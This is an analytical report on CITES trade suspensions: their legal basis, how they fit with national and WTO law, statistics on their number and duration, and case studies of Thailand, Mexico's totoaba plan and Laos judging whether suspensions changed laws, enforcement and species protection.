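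Captive breeding is less clear-cut. The treaty relaxes its controls for animals "bred in captivity" but, as IUCN points out, does not define the phrase. A resolution defines it. Among other things, the breeding stock should have produced a second generation in a controlled environment, or breeders should be managing it in a way that has reliably produced one elsewhere. If a farm exports the first generation born there and its government considers those animals captive-bred, the government has departed from the resolution. Whether it has also violated the treaty depends on whether the resolution gives the only reasonable reading of "bred in captivity."

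Consent is a good argument for the narrow view. If the committee can suspend trade over a resolution, parties face sanctions under rules they never ratified and cannot opt out of. Parties can enter reservations against new listings but not against resolutions, presumably because resolutions are not binding. Scanlon recalls that Zimbabwe objected to a resolution at CoP18, in 2019, on where exporters could send certain live animals. It could only write to Switzerland, the depositary, to say that it would not implement the resolution.

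Practice supports the broad view. Without resolutions, many of the treaty's duties are too vague to check. For example, the duty to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the convention could mean almost anything.

Paragraph 30 allows a compromise because it requires every suspension to be based on the treaty as well as on any resolutions that apply. Read literally, it means a resolution can explain what an article requires but cannot replace the article. Scanlon takes roughly this position. This reading would not prevent many suspensions, but the Secretariat would have to name the article each time. According to the IISD report, many parties at SC77 asked it to do this because they could not tell which provisions the countries concerned had failed to meet.

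### From recommendation to refusal at the border

A suspension has no effect inside a country without national law to implement it. Andrew explains that CITES is not self-executing, so each party has to pass legislation before officials can apply it. A country without adequate legislation has no framework for checking permits or seizing illegal shipments. Some of the 65 parties whose laws were still incomplete in November 2025 may therefore be unable to carry out a suspension even if they want to.

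In the European Union, the main law is Regulation 338/97. It is stricter than the treaty because it requires an import permit for Appendix II species as well as for Appendix I. National authorities can therefore carry out a suspension simply by refusing the import permit on conservation grounds. The European Commission can also restrict imports of a species from a particular country for the whole EU under Article 4(6).

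EU governments also coordinate before the committee meets. Under a Council decision of the European Union (2019), their agreed position for CoP18 was also to guide them at the two Standing Committee meetings held around it.

Unlike CITES, the EU has a court with compulsory jurisdiction. Fuchs recounts that in 1990 the European Court of Justice held that France had infringed Community law by granting a CITES import permit without proper grounds. For disputes between parties, Article XVIII of CITES provides only for negotiation and then, if both sides consent, arbitration.

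In the United States, the Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to trade in specimens "contrary to the provisions of the Convention". On its face, this wording covers some suspensions better than others. If the committee has acted because a country's exports appear unsustainable, American officials can reason that the export permit does not meet Article IV. But if the country has only failed to send its reports, a shipment may satisfy every condition in the treaty, and officials would then need another power in American law to refuse it.

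The US president has a much broader power under the Pelly Amendment, which allows import restrictions against countries whose nationals undermine a conservation agreement. In the early 1990s, CITES asked its members to consider trade sanctions against China and Taiwan over rhinoceros horn and tiger parts. In 1994, the United States imposed them on Taiwan alone. The CITES recommendation gave the United States a reason to act and some political cover, but the United States acted under its own law and chose the target itself.

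### World trade rules

Most CITES parties are also members of the WTO, and WTO members have obligations to each other on imports under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers trade in goods. Article XI generally forbids members to ban or restrict imports by means other than duties. Article I requires them to treat like products from all members alike, and Article XIII extends this to any restrictions they impose. A country that refuses giant clams from the Solomon Islands while still buying them from a neighbour appears to break all three. If so, the refusal is no longer retorsion, and the country needs a legal excuse for it.

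Andrew identifies two exceptions in Article XX of the GATT that could cover CITES measures. Paragraph (b) allows measures "necessary" to protect animal or plant life. Paragraph (g) sets a looser test, allowing measures "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, provided that the country imposing them also restricts production or consumption at home. Under either paragraph, the country must not discriminate arbitrarily or use conservation as a disguise for protecting its own producers.

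A suspension for one species, based on scientific doubts about whether exports are sustainable, should fit these exceptions fairly well. A suspension for all listed species because a government sent no annual reports is harder to defend, since it also stops trade in plants that may be abundant. The importing country would have to make the reasonable but less direct argument that nobody can manage trade sustainably without records of it.

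A 1998 WTO ruling suggests that fair procedure would also matter. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fleets to protect sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban related to conservation, and cited the turtles' listing in CITES Appendix I as evidence that they were exhaustible. The United States still lost because of how it had applied the ban, including its failure to give exporting countries a formal chance to respond to the case against them. CITES gives countries that chance, and its measures are multilateral, which should help an importing country defend a suspension. The defence would be weaker if the committee had rushed through the letters, warnings and deadlines in its own guide, so Scanlon's complaint also matters outside CITES.

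Another defence is that CITES overrides GATT between countries that have joined both. Lawyers used to argue that CITES prevailed because it was later than the original GATT of 1947, but the WTO's members adopted a legally distinct GATT in 1994. Andrew therefore gives more attention to the view of Robert Hudec, a trade law scholar, that the more specific treaty prevails even if it is older. Hudec thought that a country could be taken to have waived its GATT rights if it signed an environmental agreement "authorising other signatories to impose trade restrictions against it".

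Whether CITES is such an agreement depends on the original question of whether it authorises suspensions. It clearly authorises the permit system, but it authorises suspensions only if Article XIV does. Neither argument works against a WTO member that never joined CITES, because that country hasn't agreed to the treaty's terms.

No WTO panel has ruled on these questions. According to Scanlon, as of January 2024 no country had brought a WTO dispute directly challenging a CITES compliance measure, though some had threatened to. The 1994 US sanctions on Taiwan could not have led to one because Taiwan did not join the WTO until 2002. In a 2015 joint booklet with CITES, the WTO said the two systems had "meshed well", which is a favorable sign but not a legal ruling.

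Voigt and Scanlon expect a party to eventually challenge a suspension at the WTO, because CITES now covers sharks and timber species that are worth far more money. Only WTO members can be sued there, so the party would have to bring its case against an importing country that had followed the Standing Committee's recommendation, not against the Committee itself. The importing country would then have to justify the import ban as its own.

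## How often have suspensions been used, and how long do they last?

Sand counted at least 43 states that faced a suspension between 1985 and 2013, or about three new states every two years, so the lack of a WTO case does not mean that suspensions are rare. His figure does not show how many suspensions each state had or how long they lasted.

Nobody seems to have compiled a complete record of suspensions. CITES's *Draft decisions on scope and application of a recommendation to suspend trade* (2025) proposed asking the Secretariat to analyse their history. The Standing Committee considered this in February 2025, but according to CITES, the draft decision it sent to the Conference asked instead for guidance on the scope of suspensions. The United Kingdom wanted the guidance to include standard terminology for describing suspensions. That would help, because some existing figures count states,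 while others count recommendations or pairs of a species and a country.

### What the figures count

The broadest recent list is in *Report of the Chair* (2022) by Carolina Caceres, who chaired the Standing Committee for Canada. It includes 34 suspensions then in force against 26 countries, 20 of them in Africa. One entry can cover several species, so ten species from the Solomon Islands, seven of them giant clams, take up only two entries.

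The true total was probably higher than 34, because the list was an update, not a full inventory. Caceres (2019), in *Report of the Chair*, listed three suspensions as still in force that the later list does not show as either current or withdrawn, including one on Djibouti and one on Nigerian rosewood. Voigt and Scanlon counted 31 recommendations in force in early 2023, all against developing countries. Their figure may be lower only because of how they grouped the recommendations, which they do not explain.

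The Review of Significant Trade has better records. The Secretariat counts these suspensions by species-country pair, so a suspension covering six kinds of clam from one country counts as six. In January 2016, 80 pairs had been suspended for more than two years, according to CITES's *Review of Standing Committee recommendations to suspend trade* (2016). Two years later the total was 66, according to CITES's *Review of recommendations to suspend trade made more than two years ago* (2018). The species in Caceres's 2022 list add up to 46 pairs.

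As of November 2024, 38 species-country pairs were under suspension, according to CITES's *Review of Significant Trade in specimens of Appendix-II species* (2025). The other 53 of the 91 pairs it covers were under review but had no suspension date. Between 2016 and 2024, the number of suspended pairs fell by more than half, while the number of affected countries fell only from 24 to 19.

The number of pairs is a poor guide to how much trade has stopped. The 2016 list included a Malagasy chameleon, *Furcifer tuzetae*, that scientists knew from a single specimen. Another chameleon on the list, *Calumma tarzan*, was listed as suspended since January 1995, although scientists had described it only recently. The original suspension presumably covered a whole group of chameleons, so the list grew when the parties recognised a new species within the group.

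The official lists have also contained mistakes. In August 2011 the committee lifted its suspensions on 15 other Malagasy chameleons, but the Secretariat did not correct its public list until November 2015. Until then, a customs officer who followed the list would have refused animals that the committee had cleared for trade.

### Grounds and scope

Of the 34 suspensions on Caceres's 2022 list, 21 came from the Review of Significant Trade and nine from Article XIII. Two were for missing annual reports, one was for inadequate laws, and one was tied to an action plan for Malagasy rosewood and ebony.

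Thirty of the 34 suspensions applied only to named species. The other four were country-wide and affected three countries: Guinea under Article XIII, Libya over its reporting, and São Tomé and Príncipe over both its reporting and its laws. According to the Congressional Research Service figures given earlier, 12 countries were under country-wide suspensions by November 2025. The use of country-wide suspensions has probably grown, although gaps in the 2022 list may account for some of the difference.

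Between the Conferences of 2016 and 2019, Caceres recorded only seven new suspensions, four under Article XIII and three for missing reports. None came from the Review of Significant Trade, even though it accounts for most suspensions in force. One reason for this difference is that the Review's suspensions last so long. They also tend to come in bursts, and 20 of the pairs on the January 2018 list dated from February or March 2016.

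Seven may be an undercount. IISD (2018) reported that in October 2018 the committee suspended trade in rosewood, pangolins and African grey parrots from particular countries. Caceres's 2019 table lists new suspensions for the rosewood and pangolins but not the parrots, though her 2022 list includes a suspension on grey parrots from the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Suspensions over national laws depend heavily on deadlines set by the Conference. Before the committee's January 2016 meeting, the Conference had told it to suspend commercial trade with certain countries that still lacked adequate laws, starting 60 days after the meeting, according to CITES. Guinea-Bissau's suspension dates from that March. In October 2018 the committee agreed to send formal warnings, a milder measure, to countries that had reported no progress on their laws since the 2016 Conference. CITES named 15 of them,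 including Belarus, Jordan and Seychelles. Only one of the 15, São Tomé and Príncipe, was on the 2022 list for its laws.

Ivory action plans have produced few suspensions. The January 2016 measures affected three countries, according to *CITES meeting takes bold decisions in fight against illicit wildlife trafficking*, published by the South African trade law centre tralac.

### Several countries at once

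The committee decides most cases at its meetings, so it often issues several suspensions at once. In July 2012 it penalised seven countries for inadequate laws or missing reports. The measures took effect on 1 October, so the governments had about two months to act.

At least seven species-specific suspensions date from 7 September 2012, about six weeks after the same meeting. They covered hippopotamuses and a lizard from Mozambique, a timber tree from Côte d'Ivoire, chameleons from Niger and Equatorial Guinea, and two turtles from Laos. Three of them, on the timber tree, the lizard and the Niger chameleon, were still in force in November 2024.

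Suspensions that begin on the same day can last for very different lengths of time. On 30 January 2018, Djibouti, Dominica, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines were suspended for failing to submit annual reports. Saint Vincent's suspension lasted nine days, and Dominica's lasted about three and a half months, ending on 17 May. Djibouti's was still in force when Caceres reported in 2019, and Djibouti was under a suspension of all trade in November 2025. If that was the same suspension, it had lasted almost eight years.

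On 8 June 2022 the Secretariat notified parties of trade suspensions on West African rosewood from six countries: the Central African Republic, Chad, Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Mali and Togo. A suspension of all trade with Chad, imposed for missing reports, had ended only five days earlier.

### How long the lifted suspensions lasted

The table gives the lengths of 14 suspensions that ended between 2017 and 2023. The start and end dates come from Caceres's two reports and the Secretariat's papers on the Review of Significant Trade.

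| Country | What the suspension covered | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | All listed species | January 2018 | February 2018 | 9 days |
| Dominica | All listed species | January 2018 | May 2018 | 3½ months |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | All listed species | March 2016 | January 2017 | 10 months |
| Guinea-Bissau | All listed species, commercial trade | March 2016 | January 2018 | 22 months |
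| Lesotho | All listed species | May 2013 | July 2017 | 4 years 2 months |
| Central African Republic | Grey parrots | March 2016 | January 2018 | 22 months |
| Mozambique | Hippopotamuses | September 2012 | January 2018 | 5 years 4 months |
| Laos | Long-tailed macaques | February 2016 | April 2022 | 6 years 3 months |
| Guinea, South Sudan and Sudan (one each) | Black crowned cranes | May 2013 | January 2020 | 6 years 9 months |
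| Cameroon | One chameleon | March 2016 | November 2023 | 7 years 8 months |
| Equatorial Guinea | Grey parrots | August 2008 | January 2018 | 9 years 5 months |
| Equatorial Guinea | One chameleon | September 2012 | November 2023 | 11 years 2 months |

The median length is ten months for the five country-wide suspensions and six years nine months for the nine species-specific ones. The sample is small, but the gap is wide and fits the difference between the procedures, since a government can send its missing reports in a week, while a population survey needs money and may take years.

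Country-wide suspensions are not always short. Guinea and Libya were both under one in spring 2022 and in November 2025, either continuously or after a break. Countries that are released quickly may also be suspended again. São Tomé and Príncipe's suspension for failing to report was lifted in January 2017, but by May 2022 the country was suspended again for the same reason.

### How many have ended

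The number of withdrawals is even less certain than the number of suspensions. In 2019 Caceres wrote that the committee had withdrawn six suspensions since the 2016 Conference, but the report's own table lists eight withdrawal dates. The figure of six is correct if it excludes Dominica and Saint Vincent, whose suspensions both began and ended within the period. Her 2022 report lists another seven withdrawals.

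Those 15 are only some of the total. More than a dozen pairs on the January 2018 list, including several snakes and turtles from Laos and a seahorse from Viet Nam, are missing from the 2022 list, and neither of Caceres's reports records their withdrawal. None was on the November 2024 list either, so the committee had evidently lifted these suspensions.

The oldest suspensions in this group were on Fischer's lovebird and the pancake tortoise from Tanzania. Both began in April 1993 and were still in force in January 2018, more than 24 years later.

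Many suspensions also ended between the reviews of January 2016 and January 2018. The first review advised that half of the 80 pairs could be removed from the list, mostly because nobody expected significant trade in them. By the second review, at least 30 of the 80 had been removed.

### What is still in force

The latest full list for the Review of Significant Trade, from November 2024, has 38 suspended pairs. They are grouped here by the date the suspension began.

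| In force since | Pairs | Countries and species |
|---|---|---|
| January 1995 | 8 | Madagascar (a parrot, a chameleon and four day geckos), Solomon Islands (two birdwing butterflies) |
| 2001 to 2003 | 5 | Democratic Republic of Congo and Togo (a parrot), Solomon Islands (a skink), Mozambique (a lizard), Haiti (queen conch) |
| 2006 to 2010 | 5 | Grenada (queen conch), Mali (a lizard), Equatorial Guinea (African cherry, a tree), Laos and Belize (an orchid each) |
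| 2012 to 2014 | 6 | Côte d'Ivoire (a timber tree), Mozambique (a lizard), Niger (a chameleon), Benin and Ghana (emperor scorpion), Tanzania (grey crowned crane) |
| February 2016 | 13 | Solomon Islands (six giant clams), Benin (two chameleons and a tortoise), Ghana (two chameleons), Guinea and Senegal (a seahorse) |
| January 2020 | 1 | Cameroon (a chameleon) |

Thirteen of these suspensions were more than 20 years old, and another 11 were between 10 and 20. The median age was about 12 years, and the newest suspension was nearly five years old.

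A list like this exaggerates how long a typical suspension lasts, because the longer a suspension runs, the more likely it is to be in force when a list is published. Following suspensions that began at about the same time gives a fairer measure. Of the 20 pairs on the January 2018 list that had been suspended since early 2016, 12 were still suspended in November 2024, almost nine years later. This count leaves out any suspensions that ended before January 2018, such as the one on grey parrots from the Central African Republic, so the true share is somewhat lower. Even so, a suspension of this kind that began in 2016 had a good chance of lasting most of a decade.

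The committee has reviewed these long-running suspensions irregularly. The Secretariat produced comprehensive overviews in 2008 and 2010, had no money for one in 2012, and commissioned the next for January 2016. In 2018 it could afford a detailed study of only some of the pairs, and it wrote to the other countries for updates.

The November 2024 list leaves out suspensions under other procedures. For example, it shows West African rosewood from Nigeria as under review with no suspension date, although Nigeria was under an Article XIII suspension for the same tree in February 2025.

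The latest list of country-wide suspensions is from November 2025. Grenada and Guinea are on both that list and the list of suspensions for particular species, so even if either government satisfied the scientists about its conch or seahorses, it still could not export them commercially.

Both lists predate SC81, held in Geneva from 2 to 6 November 2026. Its agenda included Article XIII cases and ivory action plans, according to the Geneva Environment Network.

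## Did suspensions change what countries did?

The lists show when a country satisfied the committee, but a government can do that by passing a law, sending in its missing reports, or changing how its customs officers, police and permit office work. The treaty's purpose is to keep trade from wiping out wild species. There is fairly good evidence that suspensions led to laws and reports, thin evidence that they changed enforcement, and very weak evidence that they protected species.

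Sand (2017), in *International protection of endangered species in the face of wildlife trade*, considers the suspensions successful when measured by how long a sanctioned state takes to return to compliance, but questions their effectiveness by other measures. Time to compliance is easy to calculate from the Secretariat's notices, but it depends heavily on what the committee asked for, which has often been a document.

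### The United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Italy

The suspension of the United Arab Emirates began in 1985, when the country was a transit point for ivory. Its government first responded by withdrawing from CITES in the late 1980s, which left it with no duties under the treaty. Withdrawal did not reopen the trade, because a suspension can also cover a country outside the treaty, and this may be why the Emirates rejoined in 1990, when the suspension ended.

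Thailand came under suspension in April 1991. In the 1980s, according to Andrew, it had neither an effective wildlife law nor effective border controls, so smugglers brought in crocodilians, primates, birds and plants and re-exported them worldwide. Thailand's Management Authority repeatedly gave orchid exporters blank CITES certificates. The government passed a new wildlife law in 1992, and the suspension ended after about a year.

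Recorded trade also fell. Thailand's net exports of reptile skins dropped from about 1,038,000 in 1990 to 294,000 in 1991 and 8,000 in 1992, according to trade data in Andrew's study. They were only 77,000 in 1994, two years after the suspension ended. The suspension probably caused much of the drop, but exports had also fallen from 1.2 million to 260,000 between 1987 and 1988, when there was no suspension.

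Unrecorded trade may have continued. In November 1991, the Secretariat learned that people in Thailand were forging Malaysian permits, and that other parties had already accepted many of them. The forgeries could have helped Thai exporters whose own government's permits were no longer accepted, although Andrew does not say that this was the motive.

Italy was a wealthy importer with a large leather industry. Its suspension began in mid-1992 and ended in 1993, after the government had tightened its law and penalties. Like Thailand, Italy could draft and pass a law within months once ministers wanted one. The two cases are good evidence that a suspension can make ministers want such a law, at least where the trade matters to the country, but much weaker evidence about what inspectors did afterwards.

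### Ivory plans in 2015 and 2016

In March 2015, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Laos and Nigeria came under commercial trade suspensions because they had not delivered their ivory action plans. By January 2016, tralac listed all three among the 14 parties that were carrying out such plans but had not finished. The committee had therefore received the plans it demanded less than a year after the suspensions.

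Laos and Nigeria then failed to report on what they had done under their plans. The committee suspended their commercial trade again in January 2016, along with Angola's. None of the three was on Caceres's 2022 list for its ivory plan, so they had presumably sent their reports by then.

Reports about a plan are poor evidence that anyone is intercepting ivory. In February 2025, nine years after Angola's suspension, the committee was still singling the country out. In *A deep dive into the wins and losses for wildlife and forests*, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that attends the meetings, attributed this to Angola's continuing role in the illegal ivory trade. For Nigeria, *A theory of change to improve conservation outcomes through CITES* (Challender, ’t Sas-Rolfes and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 survey of 197 people, including hunters, park staff and law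 enforcement officers, in which 82 did not know that the country belonged to CITES.

The committee found in January 2016 that China, Kenya, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam had largely carried out their plans. None of the five was suspended over ivory plans in 2015 or 2016. This may only mean that governments with stronger administrations finish their plans and so avoid suspension. But there is little sign that the suspensions led countries to do anything beyond the paperwork.

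### Mexico: 17 days

Mexico's case is better documented. The totoaba is a large fish from the Gulf of California whose swim bladder smugglers sell in Asia for enormous profits. The gillnets poachers set for it also drown the vaquita, the world's smallest porpoise, which lives only in the upper gulf. In November 2022, the committee gave Mexico until 28 February 2023 to submit an adequate plan for keeping illegal fishers and gillnets out of the vaquita's habitat. It also told the Secretariat to announce a suspension if the plan fell short, without waiting for another committee meeting.

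Mexico sent a draft compliance plan on 9 February, received detailed comments a week later and submitted its final plan one day before the deadline. According to CITES's *Compliance action plan of Mexico on Totoaba (Totoaba macdonaldi)* (2023), the Secretariat found the plan inadequate, in part because it lacked clear time frames and milestones. On 27 March, the Secretariat announced a suspension of all commercial trade with Mexico in listed species.

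This put pressure on businesses that had nothing to do with totoaba. Mexico sells more than 3,000 listed items commercially, including crocodile and snake skins, mahogany, pet reptiles and orchids, according to CFSI's *CITES lifts sanctions on Mexico related to illegal fishing, vaquita protections* (2023). Makers of exotic-leather boots in Guanajuato state had containers stopped, according to a former head of a local industry body quoted in Serma's *CITES lifts restrictions that would affect exotic boots* (2023).

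Barrera and Pulice reported in *Mexico failed the totoaba* that the government complained of unfair treatment, but it also sent a delegation to Geneva. The delegates arrived on the day of the announcement and spent four days revising the plan with the Secretariat's staff. Mexico submitted the new version on 7 April. The Secretariat judged it adequate and lifted the suspension on 13 April, according to CITES's *Withdrawal of a recommendation to suspend trade* (2023). A commentary in Mexico Today had predicted that the sanctions would end quickly and cost Mexico little if it satisfied the letter of the demand.

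The change at sea was much smaller. Before the committee's November 2023 meeting, IUCN specialists said there was no evidence that the number of gillnets had fallen in the vaquita refuge outside a small core called the Zero Tolerance Area, Mexico News Daily reported. By February 2025, according to EIA, the Secretariat had concluded that Mexico had missed its deadlines for penalising illegal fishers, monitoring vessels, sharing information with Interpol and introducing safer fishing gear. EIA and three other groups called for a new suspension, but Mexico instead got an extension until the committee's November 2026 meeting.

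Some enforcement improved, or at least continued. EIA says the Mexican navy and the conservation group Sea Shepherd prevent most illegal fishing in the Zero Tolerance Area. At the November 2026 meeting, Mexican officials reported more than 800 checks on small boats that year and new radar on patrol vessels, according to Cuarto Poder's *Presentan acciones para proteger a la vaquita marina*.

Less than three weeks before that meeting, however, Mexico had cut the area where it bans gillnets by about 86%, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026). The president said the change would help fishing communities, according to Reuters' *Mexico shrinks protected area as world’s rarest porpoise battles extinction* (2026). The Center and two other groups sued. In December a Mexican appeals court granted the vaquita limited temporary protection,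 provisionally finding that the new rules were a step backwards, according to the Center's *Mexican Court Grants Limited Protection to Vaquita, Recognizes Rules Rollback* (2026).

The suspension therefore quickly got Mexico to produce a better plan, but Mexico did not carry it out. The plan was still useful because its dates let the Secretariat later show which commitments Mexico had missed.

### Laos: results on paper

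Laos has been in proceedings since 2016 and was suspended from all commercial trade years later, though the exact year is uncertain. EIA's *Good news from CITES (CoP20) for almost all the species* reports that the Secretariat dated the suspension to 2022. But in March 2022 the committee had only warned Laos and set a deadline in February 2023, so 2023 seems more likely. The same account dates a later concession on plants to 2024, but the committee agreed to it in February 2025.

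That concession let Laos export agarwood, a fragrant wood, if it set an export quota based on a scientific finding that the trade was not harmful. The Secretariat had advised keeping the full suspension. Viet Nam, Malaysia, China and Thailand were among the countries that supported Laos. EIA objected that the concession could remove an important economic incentive for Laos to act against tiger farms and illegal trade.

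Laos then tried to get the rest of the suspension lifted, mainly so that its farms could export long-tailed macaques. Before the meeting in November 2025, it said it had fully or substantially carried out the committee's recommendations. It also threatened to use the treaty's dispute procedure to claim $67 million from the committee's members for its economic losses. The Secretariat replied that Laos had made progress on paper but had not yet achieved a measurable effect in practice, and the committee kept the suspension in place.

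EIA, which campaigns for tougher measures, reports that shops in Vientiane and Luang Prabang openly sell ivory, rhino horn and tiger bone wine. Laos disputes EIA's evidence, but the Secretariat reported that the Lao health ministry had confirmed that it accepted rhino horn as an ingredient in medicines. A new wildlife law will not achieve much if one ministry approves a product that another is supposed to keep out of trade.

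The $67 million is Laos's own figure, and Laos had a reason to exaggerate it. Even a fraction of that would be a serious loss for a small economy. The loss did not get the shops closed, though it did keep officials' attention. In March 2026, the forestry department called a meeting to review the committee's decisions and the country's progress, according to KPL's *Laos Marks Wildlife Day, Reviews CITES Commitments* (2026).

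The committee restored Mexico's trade once the country had an adequate plan, but it required Laos to show that its measures worked. A suspension that requires only an adequate plan will look quicker and more successful than one that lasts until crime falls, which will look like a failure for years.

### Does the threat get laws passed?

In 2016 the CITES Secretariat made the strongest claim for the procedure, writing that the threat of suspension had become "an extraordinarily effective tool to build political will" for new legislation. It gave no figures to support this, and it acknowledged in the same paper that nobody was systematically collecting or comparing information on how effective compliance measures were.

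By January 2016, the CITES Secretariat had identified 17 countries as priorities for improving their laws, including Kenya, Pakistan and Tanzania. Most had made progress by the Standing Committee's meeting that month, according to tralac, and the committee suspended only Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Venezuela. However, "progress" can mean a draft law, which doesn't give customs officers the power to seize anything.

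The record for all parties is less impressive. Challender and colleagues found that in late 2023, 73 parties, or 40% of the total, still lacked laws that met the treaty's requirements. The table includes earlier and later figures for comparison.

| Date | Parties with adequate laws | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | 18% | 15 of 84 laws graded, as reported by Andrew |
| About 2002 | 51% | About nine points below the 2023 figure, according to Challender and colleagues |
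| January 2016 | 51% | 88 of 181 parties needed stronger laws, as reported by tralac |
| Late 2023 | 60% | 111 parties, as reported by Challender and colleagues |
| November 2025 | 65% | 65 of 185 parties lacked a required element, according to the Congressional Research Service |

The counts are not perfectly comparable, because the first covers only a sample, chosen mostly from countries with a large wildlife trade. Still, the share has clearly improved a lot since the National Legislation Project began in 1992. Most of the improvement apparently happened in the first ten years, and the share then hardly changed until 2016. New members may explain part of the pause, since CITES grew from 138 parties in 1997 to 181 in early 2016, and a new member may not have written its law yet.

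The Secretariat's claim was about countries that face a threat, and many of the 73 may never have had a serious deadline, so the 40% figure does not refute it. Djibouti and Liberia are stronger evidence against the claim. Both were among the 17 priority countries in 2016 and have been under suspension because of their laws, yet neither had an adequate law in late 2023, according to Challender and colleagues. "Extraordinarily effective" is therefore too strong, but threats have probably led a good number of governments to pass laws that they could have passed earlier and had not got round to.

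The effect of suspensions on national laws is hard to separate from the effect of the help countries received at the same time. The Secretariat analysed their laws, advised on drafting and trained their officials. Andrew reports that the Secretariat ran two training seminars in 1989 and 20 in 1996, when 1,119 people took part. Some of the new laws of the 1990s may be due more to the seminars than to the committee.

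### Threats that work leave nothing to count

Judging the procedure by its suspensions means looking mainly at its failures. If a threat works, the government passes its law before the deadline and is not suspended. Suspended countries were unable or unwilling to act under threat, so they are also likely to act slowly after the suspension starts.

Suppose the committee threatens 20 governments with suspension unless they pass a law. Fourteen pass one in time. The committee suspends the other six, and one of those passes a law within the next few years. The success rate would be 17% (one of six) in a study of suspensions and 75% (15 of 20) in a study of threats. Measuring the effect of the threat would also require knowing how many governments would have passed laws anyway. If ten would have, the procedure added five laws.

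The absence of a suspension can also mean that the committee did not follow through on a warning. In January 2016 it suspended trade in rosewood, palisander and ebony from Madagascar, and said it would consider stopping all the country's commercial trade in listed species if there was no significant progress by 25 July. In 2022, Caceres listed the timber suspension as still in force, but did not list a country-wide one. Before counting Madagascar as a country that avoided the wider penalty by complying, a researcher would have to check whether it had made significant progress.

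To isolate the effect of the threat, a researcher would need to compare threatened countries with similar unthreatened ones over the same years. They could start with the 2016 round, when 17 of the 88 parties with inadequate laws were priorities. If those 17 passed adequate laws much faster than the other 71 over the next three years, that would be some evidence that the threat worked. It would not be conclusive, because the Secretariat did not choose the 17 at random and probably gave them more help. The best comparison would be with countries that received the same help without a deadline.

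The researcher could also check whether the threat worked better on countries with more trade to lose. A country that exports almost no listed wildlife has little reason to fear a suspension. If such countries passed laws just as quickly as large exporters, something other than the threat was probably responsible.

The three-year rule on annual reports might allow a cleaner test, since it is the same for every party. Governments that have missed two reports would normally be less likely to file the next one than governments that have missed one, because they are worse administrators. If they were more likely to file, the threat of suspension would be the obvious explanation. The Secretariat has the filing dates needed to do this study.

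The evidence on reporting is less precise. Andrew found that no more than 40% of parties filed reports on time between 1986 and 1991, and 50% in 1992, before missing reports were a standard ground for suspension. So at least some of the improvement began before the present rule. After the January 2016 meeting, 14 countries had 60 days to file, and at least one, São Tomé and Príncipe, missed the deadline.

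Filing a report also doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. For a selection of animal groups, the share of trade that only the importing country had reported rose from 53% in 1990 to 66% in 1991, according to Andrew.

### Countries that cannot comply

The long suspensions under the Review of Significant Trade look quite different from Mexico's. In January 2016, 24 parties had been under such a suspension for more than two years. According to CITES, 20 of them (83%) lacked adequate laws, compared with about half of all parties. Five of the 24 (Guinea, Kazakhstan, Niger, Solomon Islands and Sudan) had not sent an annual report since 2010.

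CITES imposes these suspensions over doubts about whether exports are sustainable, not over missing laws. More likely, the same weak administration fails at all three tasks because it has nobody to draft the law, compile the report or count the animals. Many of the governments told the reviewers that they wanted the suspensions lifted but lacked the money or technical skill to do what the scientific committees had asked.

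Shortages of money, staff and skills extend well beyond the suspended countries. Challender and colleagues examined the reports that 66 parties submitted to CITES. Of these parties, 67% reported that at least one authority lacked the money to function effectively, 67% reported a lack of staff and 56% a lack of skills. These answers fit the record of the long suspensions, and the researchers cite studies that found similar shortages in Europe and North America, though a government might exaggerate its needs in the hope of getting aid.

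The threat of a suspension can change a government's priorities, but it doesn't give a country the trained biologists it lacks. A suspension may even make things worse by cutting off export income that could have helped pay for a survey. In 2016 the Secretariat proposed wider use of compliance action plans for such countries, with realistic steps that needed little outside support and had cabinet-level approval.

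Sometimes the conditions were too demanding. In 2006, the Animals Committee asked Comoros for a national assessment and a monitoring programme for its day geckos, and a suspension followed in 2008. By 2015, observers had found two of the species in large numbers. The reviewers estimated each population to be at least in the hundreds of thousands and suggested that the assessment and monitoring might no longer be necessary. Comoros had meanwhile stopped its reptile trade voluntarily, so it had little reason to pay for either.

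A suspension puts no pressure on a country that does not want to resume the trade, and this lack of interest was common. The reviewers advised keeping 40 suspensions in place, largely because they could not tell whether the governments intended to export the species or to carry out the recommendations.

### Trade that continues elsewhere

When the committee suspends trade in a species from one country, exports of that species from neighbouring countries may rise, as the Secretariat warned in its 2016 CITES paper. Some of the increase can be legal, if buyers find another supplier. Some can be wildlife from the suspended country that smugglers take across a land border and sell under the neighbour's permits. Those permits are genuine, so an importing country will have trouble detecting the smuggling.

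Andrew describes a similar pattern with a national ban. Australia bans exports of certain parrots and cockatoos. When New Zealand's legal exports of exotic birds rose sharply, investigators suspected that some of the birds had been smuggled from Australia. Neither example includes a figure for how much trade moved. A rise in a neighbour's exports may also have an innocent cause, such as a new farm or higher demand.

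The obvious remedy is to suspend trade from the whole region at once, as the committee did with West African rosewood in 2022. The problem is harder to solve for animals that breed in captivity, because a farm can be anywhere and can pass off wild animals as captive-bred, as farms in Cambodia are suspected of doing with macaques.

Trade can also continue from the suspended country itself. The January 2016 review found apparent breaches of suspensions on six species: hippopotamuses, black crowned cranes, pancake tortoises, queen conch, a parrot and a skink. Some of this trade had gone on for several years. It could not always be blamed on the exporter, since importing countries had also failed to follow the recommendations.

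These were only the breaches that showed up in trade reports. Without systematic monitoring, it is hard to know whether a suspension failed because the government withstood the pressure or because it faced little. Voigt and Scanlon note that the compliance guidelines depend largely on the parties' continuing goodwill. That includes the countries that are supposed to refuse the shipments as well as the suspended country.

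A suspension works best where buyers can easily switch to something else. IUCN concluded in its economic analysis that if demand barely responds to price, a ban does little to reduce the incentive for illegal trade and may even encourage it. Demand for totoaba bladders is probably like this. Demand for Mexican reptile skins probably does respond to price, because bootmakers can use other leather. The 2023 suspension therefore put most of its pressure on the part of the trade that was easiest to stop.

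### Who bears the cost

The people who lose income from suspensions are often not those who broke the rules. In 2016 the Secretariat acknowledged that compliance measures can hurt rural communities in the short term, and that suspensions may penalise people who harvest wildlife sustainably. It recommended softening these effects only "as appropriate".

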